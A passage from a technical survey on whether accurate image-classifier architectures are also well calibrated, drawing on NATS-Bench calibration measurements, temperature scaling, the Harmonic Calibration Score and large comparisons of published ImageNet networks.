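If accurate architectures were usually well calibrated too, an ordinary accuracy search would be enough. Published networks are a poor way to check this, because they differ in training data, loss and schedule as well as in architecture. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, by Tao, Zhu and colleagues, avoids most of that problem by measuring calibration for every architecture in two small search spaces, with all the networks in a space trained the same way. It is the largest direct test published so far.

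### One training recipe for every architecture

Tao and colleagues used networks that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already trained for *NATS-Bench*. The weights were released so that people who design search algorithms could look up how accurate a candidate is instead of training it. One of the benchmark's two search spaces is the older NAS-Bench-201 space, which *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) still describes as one of the most widely used of these lookup tables.

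All the networks share a skeleton in which a first convolution is followed by three stacks of identical cells. Between stacks, a fixed block halves the image resolution and doubles the number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer). The network ends with an average-pooling layer and a softmax layer.

The topology space varies the cell. A cell has four nodes in a fixed order and six edges, one from each node to every later node. Each edge applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input unchanged, or a "zero" operation that passes nothing. Each node sums its inputs. Five choices for each of six edges give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, but only 6,466 are distinct because skips and zeros make many of them equivalent.

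The size space uses only the cell that performed best on CIFAR-100 and varies the network's width. Five layers each get one of eight channel counts between 8 and 64, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ settings.

The two spaces together contain 39,234 architectures. Dong and colleagues trained each one separately on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels). Tao and colleagues count each architecture once per dataset, which gives their figure of 117,702 unique networks.

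NATS-Bench trains every architecture in both search spaces with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and simple image augmentation. Training lasts 200 epochs in the topology space but 90 in the size space, so calibration can be compared fairly within each space, but comparisons between them are doubtful. Dong and colleagues point out that the shared recipe can also bias the results, because the best settings may differ from one architecture to another. Calibration depends heavily on how far a network overfits, so a different weight decay or number of epochs might well change how the architectures rank.

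For each network, Tao and colleagues computed 102 measurements. Ninety come from ECE and four related binned errors, each computed with nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling. The others include NLL, the Brier score, calibration errors that need no bins, and AUROC on two outside datasets. They set aside a fifth of each test set (2,000 images for CIFAR-10) to fit the temperatures.

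Before temperature scaling, architectures in the topology space that rank well on ECE also tend to rank well on NLL, the Brier score and the bin-free errors. The main exception is an error calculated separately for each class, with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which correlates negatively with the other measures on ImageNet16-120. The findings about networks without temperature scaling therefore don't depend much on the choice of ECE.

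### Accurate networks are better calibrated, up to a point

Among architectures with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy goes with lower ECE. Across the whole topology space the pattern disappears.

The first half of this result may follow almost entirely from differences in accuracy. Networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 are mostly overconfident, so their ECE is roughly their average confidence minus their accuracy. If all the good architectures have an average confidence near 98%, one with 91% accuracy has an ECE of about 7%, and one with 94% accuracy has an ECE of about 4%. The second has a lower ECE only because it classifies more images correctly at the same average confidence.

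Weak architectures don't follow the pattern because many of them never become overconfident. A cell made mostly of zero and pooling operations can't fit the training labels closely, so its confidence and accuracy both stay low, and its ECE may be low too.

Someone choosing an architecture to deploy mainly cares about the good networks. Among these, a search for higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 also moves towards lower ECE for most of the search. This is evidence against the claim that accurate architectures are the wrong ones for uncertainty, although the most accurate architecture does not always have the lowest ECE.

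Tao and colleagues also measured OoD detection in the topology space, computing AUROC on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. Only SVHN tests detection in the strict sense, because the noisy images still belong to the known classes. Across all the architectures, AUROC showed no correlation with ECE, and Tao and colleagues advise caution in using AUROC to judge calibration.

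They also compared ECE with robustness, using results from *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023), which tested the same 6,466 topologies on corrupted images and on images altered to cause errors. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, both kinds of robustness correlated strongly with ECE. But accuracy also correlated with ECE in that group, so it may explain both correlations. Most of the correlations faded when less accurate architectures were included, but ECE still correlated with accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in many small steps.

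### Calibration rankings rarely carry over to another dataset

Researchers often save time by searching for an architecture on a small dataset and using the best one on a larger dataset. This works acceptably for accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that the topologies rank in broadly the same order on all three datasets, although the agreement is much weaker among the best ones.

Architecture rankings by calibration hardly transfer between datasets. When Tao and colleagues ranked the topologies by ECE on each dataset, the CIFAR-10 ranking had little correlation with the CIFAR-100 ranking and none with the ImageNet16-120 ranking. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative, so searching for low ECE on CIFAR-10 would tend to pick architectures with higher ECE on ImageNet16-120. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 rankings agreed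 better. Both datasets are harder than CIFAR-10 and have many classes, which suggests that difficulty matters more than what the images look like.

Randomness in training pulls correlations towards zero, so it can weaken a real correlation but is an unlikely explanation for a negative one. Dong and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy rankings among the top fifth of topologies. Rankings based on one training run per architecture agreed with rankings based on averages over several runs at a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on ImageNet16-120. At 0.77, about one pair in nine is in the wrong order. If ECE is about as repeatable as accuracy, this much noise would weaken a real correlation without eliminating it. ECE may be less repeatable, and the benchmark paper has no comparable figure for it.

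The result extends beyond these small convolutional networks. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned eleven vision transformers on the three datasets, and ECE on ImageNet16-120 again had little correlation with ECE on the other two. They then trained six well-known hand-designed convolutional networks, such as ResNet50, with three different losses, two of which are meant to improve calibration. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still barely agreed. Both samples are too small for precise correlations, but the results are consistent with those from the 6,466 topologies.

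A search for a calibrated architecture therefore has to use the data the network will run on. These results don't support searching on CIFAR-10 and scaling up the winning cell, the compute-saving shortcut that made cell-based search popular.

### Width and choice of operations

Tao and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that deeper and wider networks tend to be worse calibrated. The size space allows a much larger test of the claim about width, and the result depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, calibration gets worse over the first few size brackets and then improves as networks grow. On ImageNet16-120, it gets steadily worse as networks grow. When all five layers widen together from 8 channels to 64, ECE rises from about 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120, while the effect on CIFAR-10 is modest.

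This is the best evidence in the benchmark for a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Wider networks in this space tend to be more accurate. On ImageNet16-120, Dong and colleagues report a test accuracy of 47.17% for the widest candidate, close to the highest in the space, 47.40%. A search for accuracy there will therefore favour wide networks, which have the worst ECE. The likely reason is that wider networks fit their training labels more completely and become more confident, but still misclassify more than half of the test images. If so, the problem is general overconfidence, the kind of miscalibration that temperature scaling corrects best.

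Cells with more parameters did not have worse ECE on average, though their ECE varied less. Tao and colleagues suggest that the earlier finding that larger networks are worse calibrated may come from survivorship bias, since studies often ignore architectures that perform badly.

Tao and colleagues looked at the 20 topologies that scored best on CIFAR-10 by a measure combining accuracy with ECE. All 20 have a skip connection on edge 4, which runs directly from the cell's input to its output. The cells mostly use convolutions on edge 1, which leaves the input, and on edges 5 and 6, which lead into the output. This resembles a ResNet, where convolutions run alongside a direct shortcut. Dong and colleagues had already found a ResNet-like cell to be the most accurate for its number of parameters on CIFAR-10, so the 20 cells may mostly show what makes a network accurate. Comparing high-ECE and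 low-ECE cells of equal accuracy would reveal more about calibration.

Jung and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison for robustness. They took the 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters, and measured each cell's average accuracy under several attacks on CIFAR-10. This accuracy ranged from about 20% to about 40%, so wiring alone can double it. The 20 most robust cells had no convolution on edge 4, and most had their two convolutions in sequence. The same grouping would work for ECE, and the data for it are public.

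### Searching with a combined score

The combined score is the Harmonic Calibration Score (HCS), which Tao and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{HCS}_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{ECE})}{\beta\,\mathrm{Acc}+(1-\mathrm{ECE})}$$

It is a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy and $1-\mathrm{ECE}$, with weights $1/(1+\beta)$ and $\beta/(1+\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on calibration. For a network with 93.91% accuracy and an ECE of 4.20%, at $\beta=3$,

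$$\mathrm{HCS}_3=\frac{4\times0.9391\times0.9580}{3\times0.9391+0.9580}=\frac{3.5986}{3.7753}=0.9532.$$

Around these values, a change of one percentage point in ECE affects HCS with $\beta=3$ as much as a change of about 2.9 points in accuracy. The constant classifier from the previous section, with 10% accuracy and an ECE of zero, scores only $0.4/1.3=0.31$, so a search would reject it. It would beat the network in the example only if $\beta$ were above about 200. The score therefore keeps a search from selecting useless classifiers, but the user must choose $\beta$, and the score comes with no rule for choosing it.

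In an appendix, Tao and colleagues ran regularized evolution, random search and local search on CIFAR-10, optimizing first for accuracy and then for HCS. Local search starts from one architecture and keeps moving to a better neighbour until there is none. The last column below gives the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is roughly the average confidence for overconfident networks.

| Algorithm | Objective | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | HCS, β=3 (%) | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
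|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution | Accuracy | 93.91 | 4.20 | 95.32 | 98.11 |
| Regularized evolution | HCS, β=3 | 93.62 | 3.90 | 95.47 | 97.52 |
| Local search | Accuracy | 94.01 | 4.25 | 95.31 | 98.26 |
| Local search | HCS, β=3 | 93.57 | 3.91 | 95.45 | 97.48 |
| Random search | Accuracy | 93.52 | 4.15 | 95.26 | 97.67 |
| Random search | HCS, β=3 | 93.55 | 4.23 | 95.21 | 97.78 |

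With evolution and local search, the new objective lowered ECE by about a third of a percentage point, but it also lowered accuracy by about as much or slightly more. With random search, it made ECE slightly worse.

The appendix doesn't give the number of runs or the spread for any of these figures, so they are hard to judge. Dong and colleagues had asked users of the benchmark to report several runs of each search. In their own 500 runs on CIFAR-10, regularized evolution found architectures with an average accuracy of 94.02% and a spread of 0.31. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.44 points, which is larger than the 0.29-point accuracy difference between the two evolution rows. If each row averaged 100 runs, that standard deviation would be 0.044 points, and the 0.29-point difference would be clearly real.

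The random-search rows suggest that the noise is substantial. Random search draws some candidates and keeps the best one by its objective. In any given draw, the candidate with the highest HCS can't have a lower HCS than the most accurate candidate, so averaged over enough runs, searching by HCS should give an HCS at least as high as searching by accuracy. In the appendix, searching by HCS instead gives a lower HCS, by 0.05 points at $\beta=3$ and by 0.14 at $\beta=2$ (94.92 against 95.06). Either there were few runs, or the search ranked candidates by different measurements from the ones in the final table, so that much of what it selected for was noise. An error of 0.14 points is about as large as the gains of evolution and local search at $\beta=3$, which are 0.15 and 0.14.

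As $\beta$ rises from 1 to 3, ECE falls at each step for both algorithms, from 4.17% to 4.14% to 3.90% for evolution and from 4.09% to 4.05% to 3.91% for local search. Noise alone would not often produce that order twice, which is one good reason to think the gain is real. But the gain is only about one standard error of an ECE measured on 5,000 images, by the calculation in the previous section, and it would matter little to anyone using the network.

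A search for robustness in the same space did much better. Jung and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times, with up to 300 architectures per run, and changed the objective from ordinary accuracy to accuracy under a weak one-step attack. For regularized evolution, accuracy under that attack rose from 63.30% to 68.82%, close to the space's best of 69.24%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 94.53% to 93.77%. Accuracy under the stronger PGD attack, which the search did not use, rose by nearly eight points. Accuracy on corrupted images did not improve. These results show that the space is varied enough and the algorithms good enough for a new objective to have a large effect. The small gain in ECE probably means that accurate architectures in this space don't differ much in calibration, at least not in ways that would justify the loss of accuracy.

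### What temperature scaling leaves to the architecture

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem with the gain. The architectures that evolution found by selecting for HCS are less accurate than those it found by selecting for accuracy. Their ECE is lower only because their average confidence fell from about 98.1% to 97.5%, which is more than their accuracy fell. Temperature scaling can lower confidence without a search or any loss of accuracy. Lowering the confidence of the more accurate architectures to 97.5% would bring their ECE to about 3.6%, already better than the 3.90% from the HCS search, and a properly fitted temperature would reduce it further.

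Tao and colleagues ranked the topologies by ECE on CIFAR-10 before and after temperature scaling and found a correlation of nearly zero between the two rankings. The same held for the transformers and for large pretrained models. For the six hand-designed networks on CIFAR-100, the correlation was negative, so the networks that were best calibrated before scaling tended to be worse calibrated than the others afterward. They also cite an earlier warning by Ashukha and colleagues that comparing the calibration of methods before recalibrating them may not rank them fairly. A search by raw ECE, or by HCS computed from raw ECE, may therefore select architectures for an advantage that disappears after fitting a single temperature.

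The near-zero correlation may arise because scaling reveals real differences between architectures that overconfidence had hidden, or because it removes nearly all the differences and leaves only measurement error to rank by. The second explanation seems to account for at least part of it. After scaling, measured ECE doubles with 100 bins and grows fivefold with 500, as expected if chance gaps in bins with few images make up most of the total. The rankings at 100 and 500 bins then have almost nothing in common, even though they come from the same networks and images. Under either explanation, the architecture with the lowest raw ECE is not necessarily the best choice.

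One reply is that a temperature fitted on ordinary images may not suit the images a network is later used on. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this with a single architecture, ResNet-101. Temperature scaling lowered its NLL from 0.64 to 0.38 on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 2.03 to 1.19 on corrupted ones. The proportional reduction was about the same, so the temperature carried over better than one would expect from this reply. There was still much room for improvement, because matrix scaling, which transforms the logits with a fitted matrix instead of a single number, reached 0.84 on the corrupted images at nearly the same accuracy. But matrix scaling is also applied after training, so the result doesn't show that a better architecture is needed.

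Comparing calibration under corruption across many architectures, with temperatures fitted on clean images, could show whether architecture matters here. Jung and colleagues have already collected part of the data by recording accuracy and average confidence for every topology on 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The gap between the two can't exceed the ECE, so a large gap would prove poor calibration without any new training. They also found that the topologies' accuracy rankings differ greatly between kinds of corruption, so a search that uses blur might not help with snow.

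The case for searching is stronger for OoD detection, because temperature scaling can do little to improve it. Scaling does sometimes change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. For example, logits of (4, 2, 2) and (4, 3, −5) give confidences of 0.79 and 0.73, but at a temperature of 4 the order reverses, with confidences of 0.45 and 0.53. In practice the effect on detection seems small. In the ResNet-101 experiments, scaling raised AUROC by 0.6 to 1.3 points, depending on the training dataset. If one architecture detects unfamiliar inputs much better than another, temperature scaling is unlikely to close the gap.

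Better calibration can even accompany worse detection. The same experiments included label smoothing, a training method that replaces the 100% target for the right class with a slightly lower one. On CIFAR-10 it improved NLL from 0.64 to 0.43 but cut AUROC from 84.0% to 72.2%. A search for architectures that are good at detection therefore needs to include detection in its objective. Tao and colleagues measured AUROC for every topology but did not use it as a search objective.

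The most direct reply is to recalibrate each candidate before scoring it, as already suggested for NLL. Fitting one temperature takes very little computation, and the benchmark already contains calibration measurements after scaling. ECE would be a bad objective for this search because it is mostly noise after scaling. NLL would be better because what remains of it after scaling is mainly refinement. The search might return the most accurate architectures again, since more accurate networks usually have better refinement. The three searches in the appendix don't show whether it would, because they used only accuracy or raw ECE.

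### Calibrating a fixed architecture by training

Since the benchmark, research has mostly kept the architecture fixed and changed how the network learns, rather than searching for a better architecture. Three people who worked on the benchmark, Tao, Dong and Xu, later co-wrote *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which builds on focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence. Lin and colleagues argue that focal loss estimates uncertainty poorly because it uses only one logit. Their method instead weights each example by its Brier score, which takes all the classes into account, and they report better results than earlier methods across various models and datasets.

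*Multi-Objective Optimization for Deep Neural Network Calibration* (Neo and Chen, 2025) combined seven existing calibration algorithms, none of which changes the architecture. On CIFAR-10, six of the algorithms used alone gave an ECE between 0.8% and 3.1%, with accuracies from 93.4% to 94.6%. The combination gave an ECE of 0.6% at about 93.8% accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The best ECE in the NATS-Bench searches was 3.90%, at 93.62% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks and test splits differ, but ECE varied by more than two points with the choice of loss and by about a third of a point with the choice of architecture.

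Kalampalikis and colleagues report even larger changes for their method, which trains the calibrator and the network together. In its simplest version, the calibrator is the network's own final layer, trained at a lower learning rate than the rest (a hundred times lower on CIFAR-100). On that dataset, ResNet-101 trained in the usual way had an ECE of 26.6%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.9%, while joint training reduced it to 8.0% and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%.

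Those figures overstate the method's benefit because the baseline was poor. A much smaller network with a ResNet-like cell reaches 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in NATS-Bench. The jointly trained networks also used a different learning rate schedule, starting at ten times the baseline's rate and cutting it tenfold every ten epochs. They had almost stopped learning after 40 epochs, which by itself limits overfitting, so some of the improvement in both accuracy and ECE may come from the schedule. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, where the baseline was less overconfident, joint training lowered NLL only from 0.81 to 0.76, and temperature scaling did equally well.

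Architecture may still matter for calibration despite these results. The loss and the architecture are separate choices, so one could search for the architecture that does best under a calibration-aware loss. The benchmark can't be used to identify that architecture, because all its networks were trained with plain cross-entropy. Tao and colleagues' small experiment with three losses suggests that the best architecture would again depend on the dataset.

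## Accuracy and uncertainty in published image classifiers

The networks in NATS-Bench are small, and few people would deploy one. People who need an image classifier usually download a large pretrained network, and several studies have measured the uncertainty of hundreds of these. The networks in these studies cover a much wider range of architectures than NATS-Bench does, and most were designed by hand, but each comes with its own training recipe.

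### Depth, width and overconfidence

The worry that accurate networks are overconfident comes in large part from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared an old network with a modern one on CIFAR-100. LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%.

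They then varied the size of a ResNet on the same dataset, first changing its depth with 64 filters in every layer, then changing the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. ECE grew substantially as either increased. Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, after which it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse.

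Guo and colleagues found that calibration varied with training as well as network size, though they did not claim to have shown causes. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving a ResNet's calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, lowered the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 12.7%.

The differences between their networks also shrink a great deal after temperature scaling:

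| Network | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | After scaling | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 3.02 | 0.93 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| DenseNet-40 | 3.28 | 0.33 | 10.37 | 1.18 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 4.12 | 0.60 | 12.67 | 0.96 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 4.52 | 0.54 | 15.00 | 2.32 |
| ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 |

A search for the lowest raw ECE among these five architectures would choose LeNet-5 on both datasets. After scaling, LeNet-5 has the worst ECE of the five on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on CIFAR-100. Tao and colleagues found the same lack of agreement between raw and scaled rankings across thousands of architectures.

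### Newer families of networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 180 classifiers from 16 families. Three recent families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. These were vision transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention) and BiT (ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets).

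On a plot of ECE against error, the three families overlapped before temperature scaling and separated after it. After scaling, the larger networks in almost every family made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. At any given accuracy, the ViTs had a lower ECE than the BiTs, and changing a BiT's size could not close the gap.

Pretraining data did not explain the gap either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. ECE after scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the smaller of two networks, and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for the larger. Longer pretraining made BiTs more accurate but less well calibrated, which moved them along their existing trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Minderer and colleagues took these results to suggest that "architecture is a major determinant of calibration properties".

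In the same data, SimCLR networks were worse calibrated than BiTs at the same accuracy. Both families are ResNets, but SimCLR learns from unlabelled images before fine-tuning. This suggests that the way a network learns can produce a gap of this kind. Differences in training might also explain the gap between ViT and BiT, since ruling out size and the amount of pretraining does not control for the rest of the training method.

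Accuracy was a better guide to calibration on altered images, such as blurred photographs or drawings of the same classes. More accurate networks tended to be better calibrated on these images, and larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones. The networks that were best calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be best calibrated on altered ones. This is compatible with the poor transfer between datasets in NATS-Bench, because each dataset there had its own separately trained networks.

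### Ranking errors and declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when its confidence score is low and pass the image to a person. This requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, but the scores do not need to be calibrated, meaning accurate as probabilities.

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured the accuracy and uncertainty estimates of 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. They scored how well each network's confidence ranks its errors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also measured coverage, the share of images a network can answer while keeping its accuracy on those images above a chosen level.

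A network can have an ECE of 0 even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as in the earlier example of constant confidence. By contrast, a hypothetical model in the paper predicts share prices and is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, yet an investor who acts only on the predictions with confidence 0.6 never loses money.

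Among the real networks, error-ranking AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.03. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) The correlation between accuracy and calibration was also close to zero. So across published networks in general, accuracy is almost useless for predicting error-ranking AUROC or calibration.

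Within a family the relationship can be strong, in either direction. In this table, a positive number means that the more accurate members of a family have better uncertainty:

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| ViT, best training recipes | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| XCiT | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
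| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |

Galil and colleagues describe strong correlations as typical within families, but the three largest families have weak correlations for calibration. Some smaller families reach exactly 1 or −1, but small families can do so by chance. If accuracy and calibration were unrelated, four networks would still give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

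The two XCiT rows are more informative because they compare the same architecture family, a variant of the vision transformer, trained with and without distillation. Distillation trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, called the teacher. With distillation, the strong link between accuracy and calibration disappears, and the link between accuracy and error ranking changes sign. The claim that XCiTs become better calibrated as they become more accurate therefore applies only to the models trained without distillation.

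One ViT reached 95% accuracy when it answered only the 80% of ImageNet images it was most confident about, and 99% when it answered only the top 47%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach either accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. Despite its high overall accuracy, it was the worst of all 523 networks at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

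The search objective may not explain EfficientNet-V2's weak results. Its architecture search rewarded accuracy, training speed and small size, but HardCoRe-NAS also came from a search that limited latency, and its fastest versions were among the best-calibrated networks in the collection after temperature scaling.

### Detecting classes the network never saw

Accuracy is a better guide to whether a network can flag images of unfamiliar classes. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones, including in a large comparison of architectures. This contradicted the paper's starting expectation that a very accurate classifier may have fitted its known classes too closely to detect new ones.

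Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested this on 525 classifiers. They took outliers from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 20,000 extra classes, and removed any class that overlapped with the 1,000 training classes. They then built a separate test for each network:

1. Measure the network's average confidence on 150 images from each outlier class. High confidence means that the class is hard to detect.
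2. Sort the classes by difficulty and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. Pick eleven groups, spaced evenly from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Compute AUROC on 50 other images from each class in those groups.

This avoids a bias in ImageNet-O, the outlier set used in Ho and colleagues' study of zero-cost proxies. Its images were chosen because they fooled one network, ResNet-50, and all the other networks tested do better on it than ResNet-50 does. The tailored tests also have a drawback, because two networks at the same difficulty level may face different classes, and some classes are hard for every network. For example, all 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a species that looks almost identical.

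Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with detection averaged over the difficulty levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, this correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some drop is normal when the range of accuracies narrows, but in the same group the correlation between error ranking and detection rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.54–0.77. So among accurate networks, those that better separate their wrong predictions from their right ones also tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

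The figure for the top fifth matters more to architecture search, which mostly chooses among candidates with similar accuracy. Searching by accuracy will avoid the networks that are worst at out-of-distribution detection, but it helps little in finding the best of the others.

### When the detection score matters more than the network

These detection results use the maximum softmax probability. Other scores can change both the results and the order of the networks. Galil and colleagues found that using the largest raw logit instead worsened detection for most networks but improved the best one, a large ViT, by 10.6%. Monte Carlo dropout generally improved detection, but in the companion study it worsened error ranking in all eleven networks tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 points of AUROC.

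The large OoD benchmarks mostly compare detection scores rather than architectures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) trains the same small ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, it adds a ViT and a Swin transformer to the usual ResNet-50. Keeping the network fixed is sensible for judging scores, but most of the benchmark therefore can't be used to determine which architecture detects best.

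Two papers show how much out-of-distribution detection can depend on the score used. In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), a small Swin transformer with 81.6% accuracy has an average AUROC of 82.5% on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests when the score is the softmax probability. With ASH, a score that first modifies the network's late activations, the same network's AUROC is 45.3%, worse than guessing. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports almost the same two figures. In its results, the share of outliers the network misses ranges from 39% with the paper's own score to 95% with ASH.

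Changing the network had a smaller effect in a benchmark from September 2026. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its classes, such as a photo of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested eight classifiers with 21 outlier-detection scores each. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images, the best score for ResNet-50 also accepted 80.2% of the outliers. DINOv3-7B had the best result of the eight, accepting 64.4% of the outliers.

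Even that 16-point difference does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models were also trained on different amounts of data. ResNet-50 was trained only on the 1.3 million labelled images of ImageNet, while DINOv3-7B, which has seven billion parameters, was trained on about 1.7 billion images before Rozumnyi and colleagues trained a single layer on top of it.

The search objective should use the same score as the finished system, because an architecture that does best with the softmax probability may not do best with another score.

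### A vision transformer with an ECE of 29%

One recent result seems to contradict the finding that vision transformers are well calibrated. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) report that a ViT was more accurate than a BiT on CIFAR-100 (78.4% against 69.6%) but had a higher ECE (28.9% against 15.3%). They call this a fundamental trade-off and suggest that BiT's residual architecture gives more reliable confidence.

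In their experiment, they froze two pretrained networks, reduced the output of each to 256 numbers and trained a small classifier on those numbers. An automatic tuner chose the classifier's size and learning rate to maximise accuracy. They used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. The ECE therefore describes a ViT's features plus a small classifier tuned for accuracy, not a ViT trained in the usual way.

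Overconfidence also can't explain all of the ViT's calibration error. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is wrong 21.6% of the time can get at most 21.6 points of ECE from overconfidence. At least 7.3 points must come from underconfident predictions.

Most of the ViT's calibration error probably comes from underconfidence. Gharoun and colleagues counted each model's most confident predictions, those with low entropy. At one threshold, the ViT had about 1,880 such predictions out of 9,000, and only 9 were wrong. The less accurate BiT had about 3,430, and 257 were wrong. The ViT's confidence was too low for answers that were nearly always right. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 49.5%.

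Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 can also correct underconfidence, but the comparison does not include it. Even without correction, the ViT had the better Brier score on CIFAR-100, at 0.402 against 0.442. On CIFAR-10 it was better on every measure, with an ECE of 0.7% against 5.2%. The result is a good reason not to tune for accuracy alone, but it is weak evidence that transformers are badly calibrated.

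### Separating architecture from training

Most of these comparisons are weaker because the models also differ in training recipe, including pretraining data, augmentation, loss, distillation and length of training. These differences are systematic, since people who design a new architecture usually tune a recipe for it, so newer architectures tend to come with newer recipes.

Galil and colleagues found that a group of vision transformers (ViTs) beat every other kind of network on calibration, error ranking and coverage, even at equal size. This advantage depended on how the ViTs were trained. Three of the seven training recipes they compared in detail produced outstanding networks.

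Galil and colleagues could not identify what made some training recipes successful. One successful recipe used no pretraining, and in eight pairs of ViTs that differed only in pretraining, it raised error-ranking AUROC by just 0.16 points. Heavy augmentation was more common in the unsuccessful recipes. The only consistent difference was batch size, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and 2,048 or less in the others, but they doubted that this could explain so large a gap.

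They also compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in one training method. Distillation improved calibration and error ranking more than any other training method they tested, often even when the teacher was worse on both. In the companion study, it also improved out-of-distribution detection at most difficulty levels. Comparing a distilled network of one design with an undistilled network of another would therefore wrongly attribute some of distillation's benefit to the architecture.

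Fewer studies hold the training recipe fixed. Guo and colleagues did when they varied depth and width, and NATS-Bench does within each of its search spaces. In these studies, size and wiring change raw ECE, sometimes by several points, but temperature scaling removes most of the difference.

The best remaining evidence for an architecture effect is that ViTs keep their lead after temperature scaling in both the Minderer and the Galil results. Only some training recipes produce that lead, so it may depend on the combination of architecture and recipe. Testing this would require training ResNets and ViTs of similar size several times with each recipe. If the best architecture depends on the recipe, a search will need to train its candidates with the same recipe as the final network. Galil and colleagues list architecture search for uncertainty among the ideas worth trying.

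### The cost of choosing by accuracy alone

In the direct comparisons between two networks, choosing the more accurate one sometimes costs a lot and sometimes nothing:

| Measure | More accurate network | Less accurate network | Cost of choosing by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110: 16.5% | LeNet-5: 4.9% | 11.7 points |
| The same after temperature scaling | ResNet-110: 1.3% | LeNet-5: 2.0% | None (0.8 points better) |
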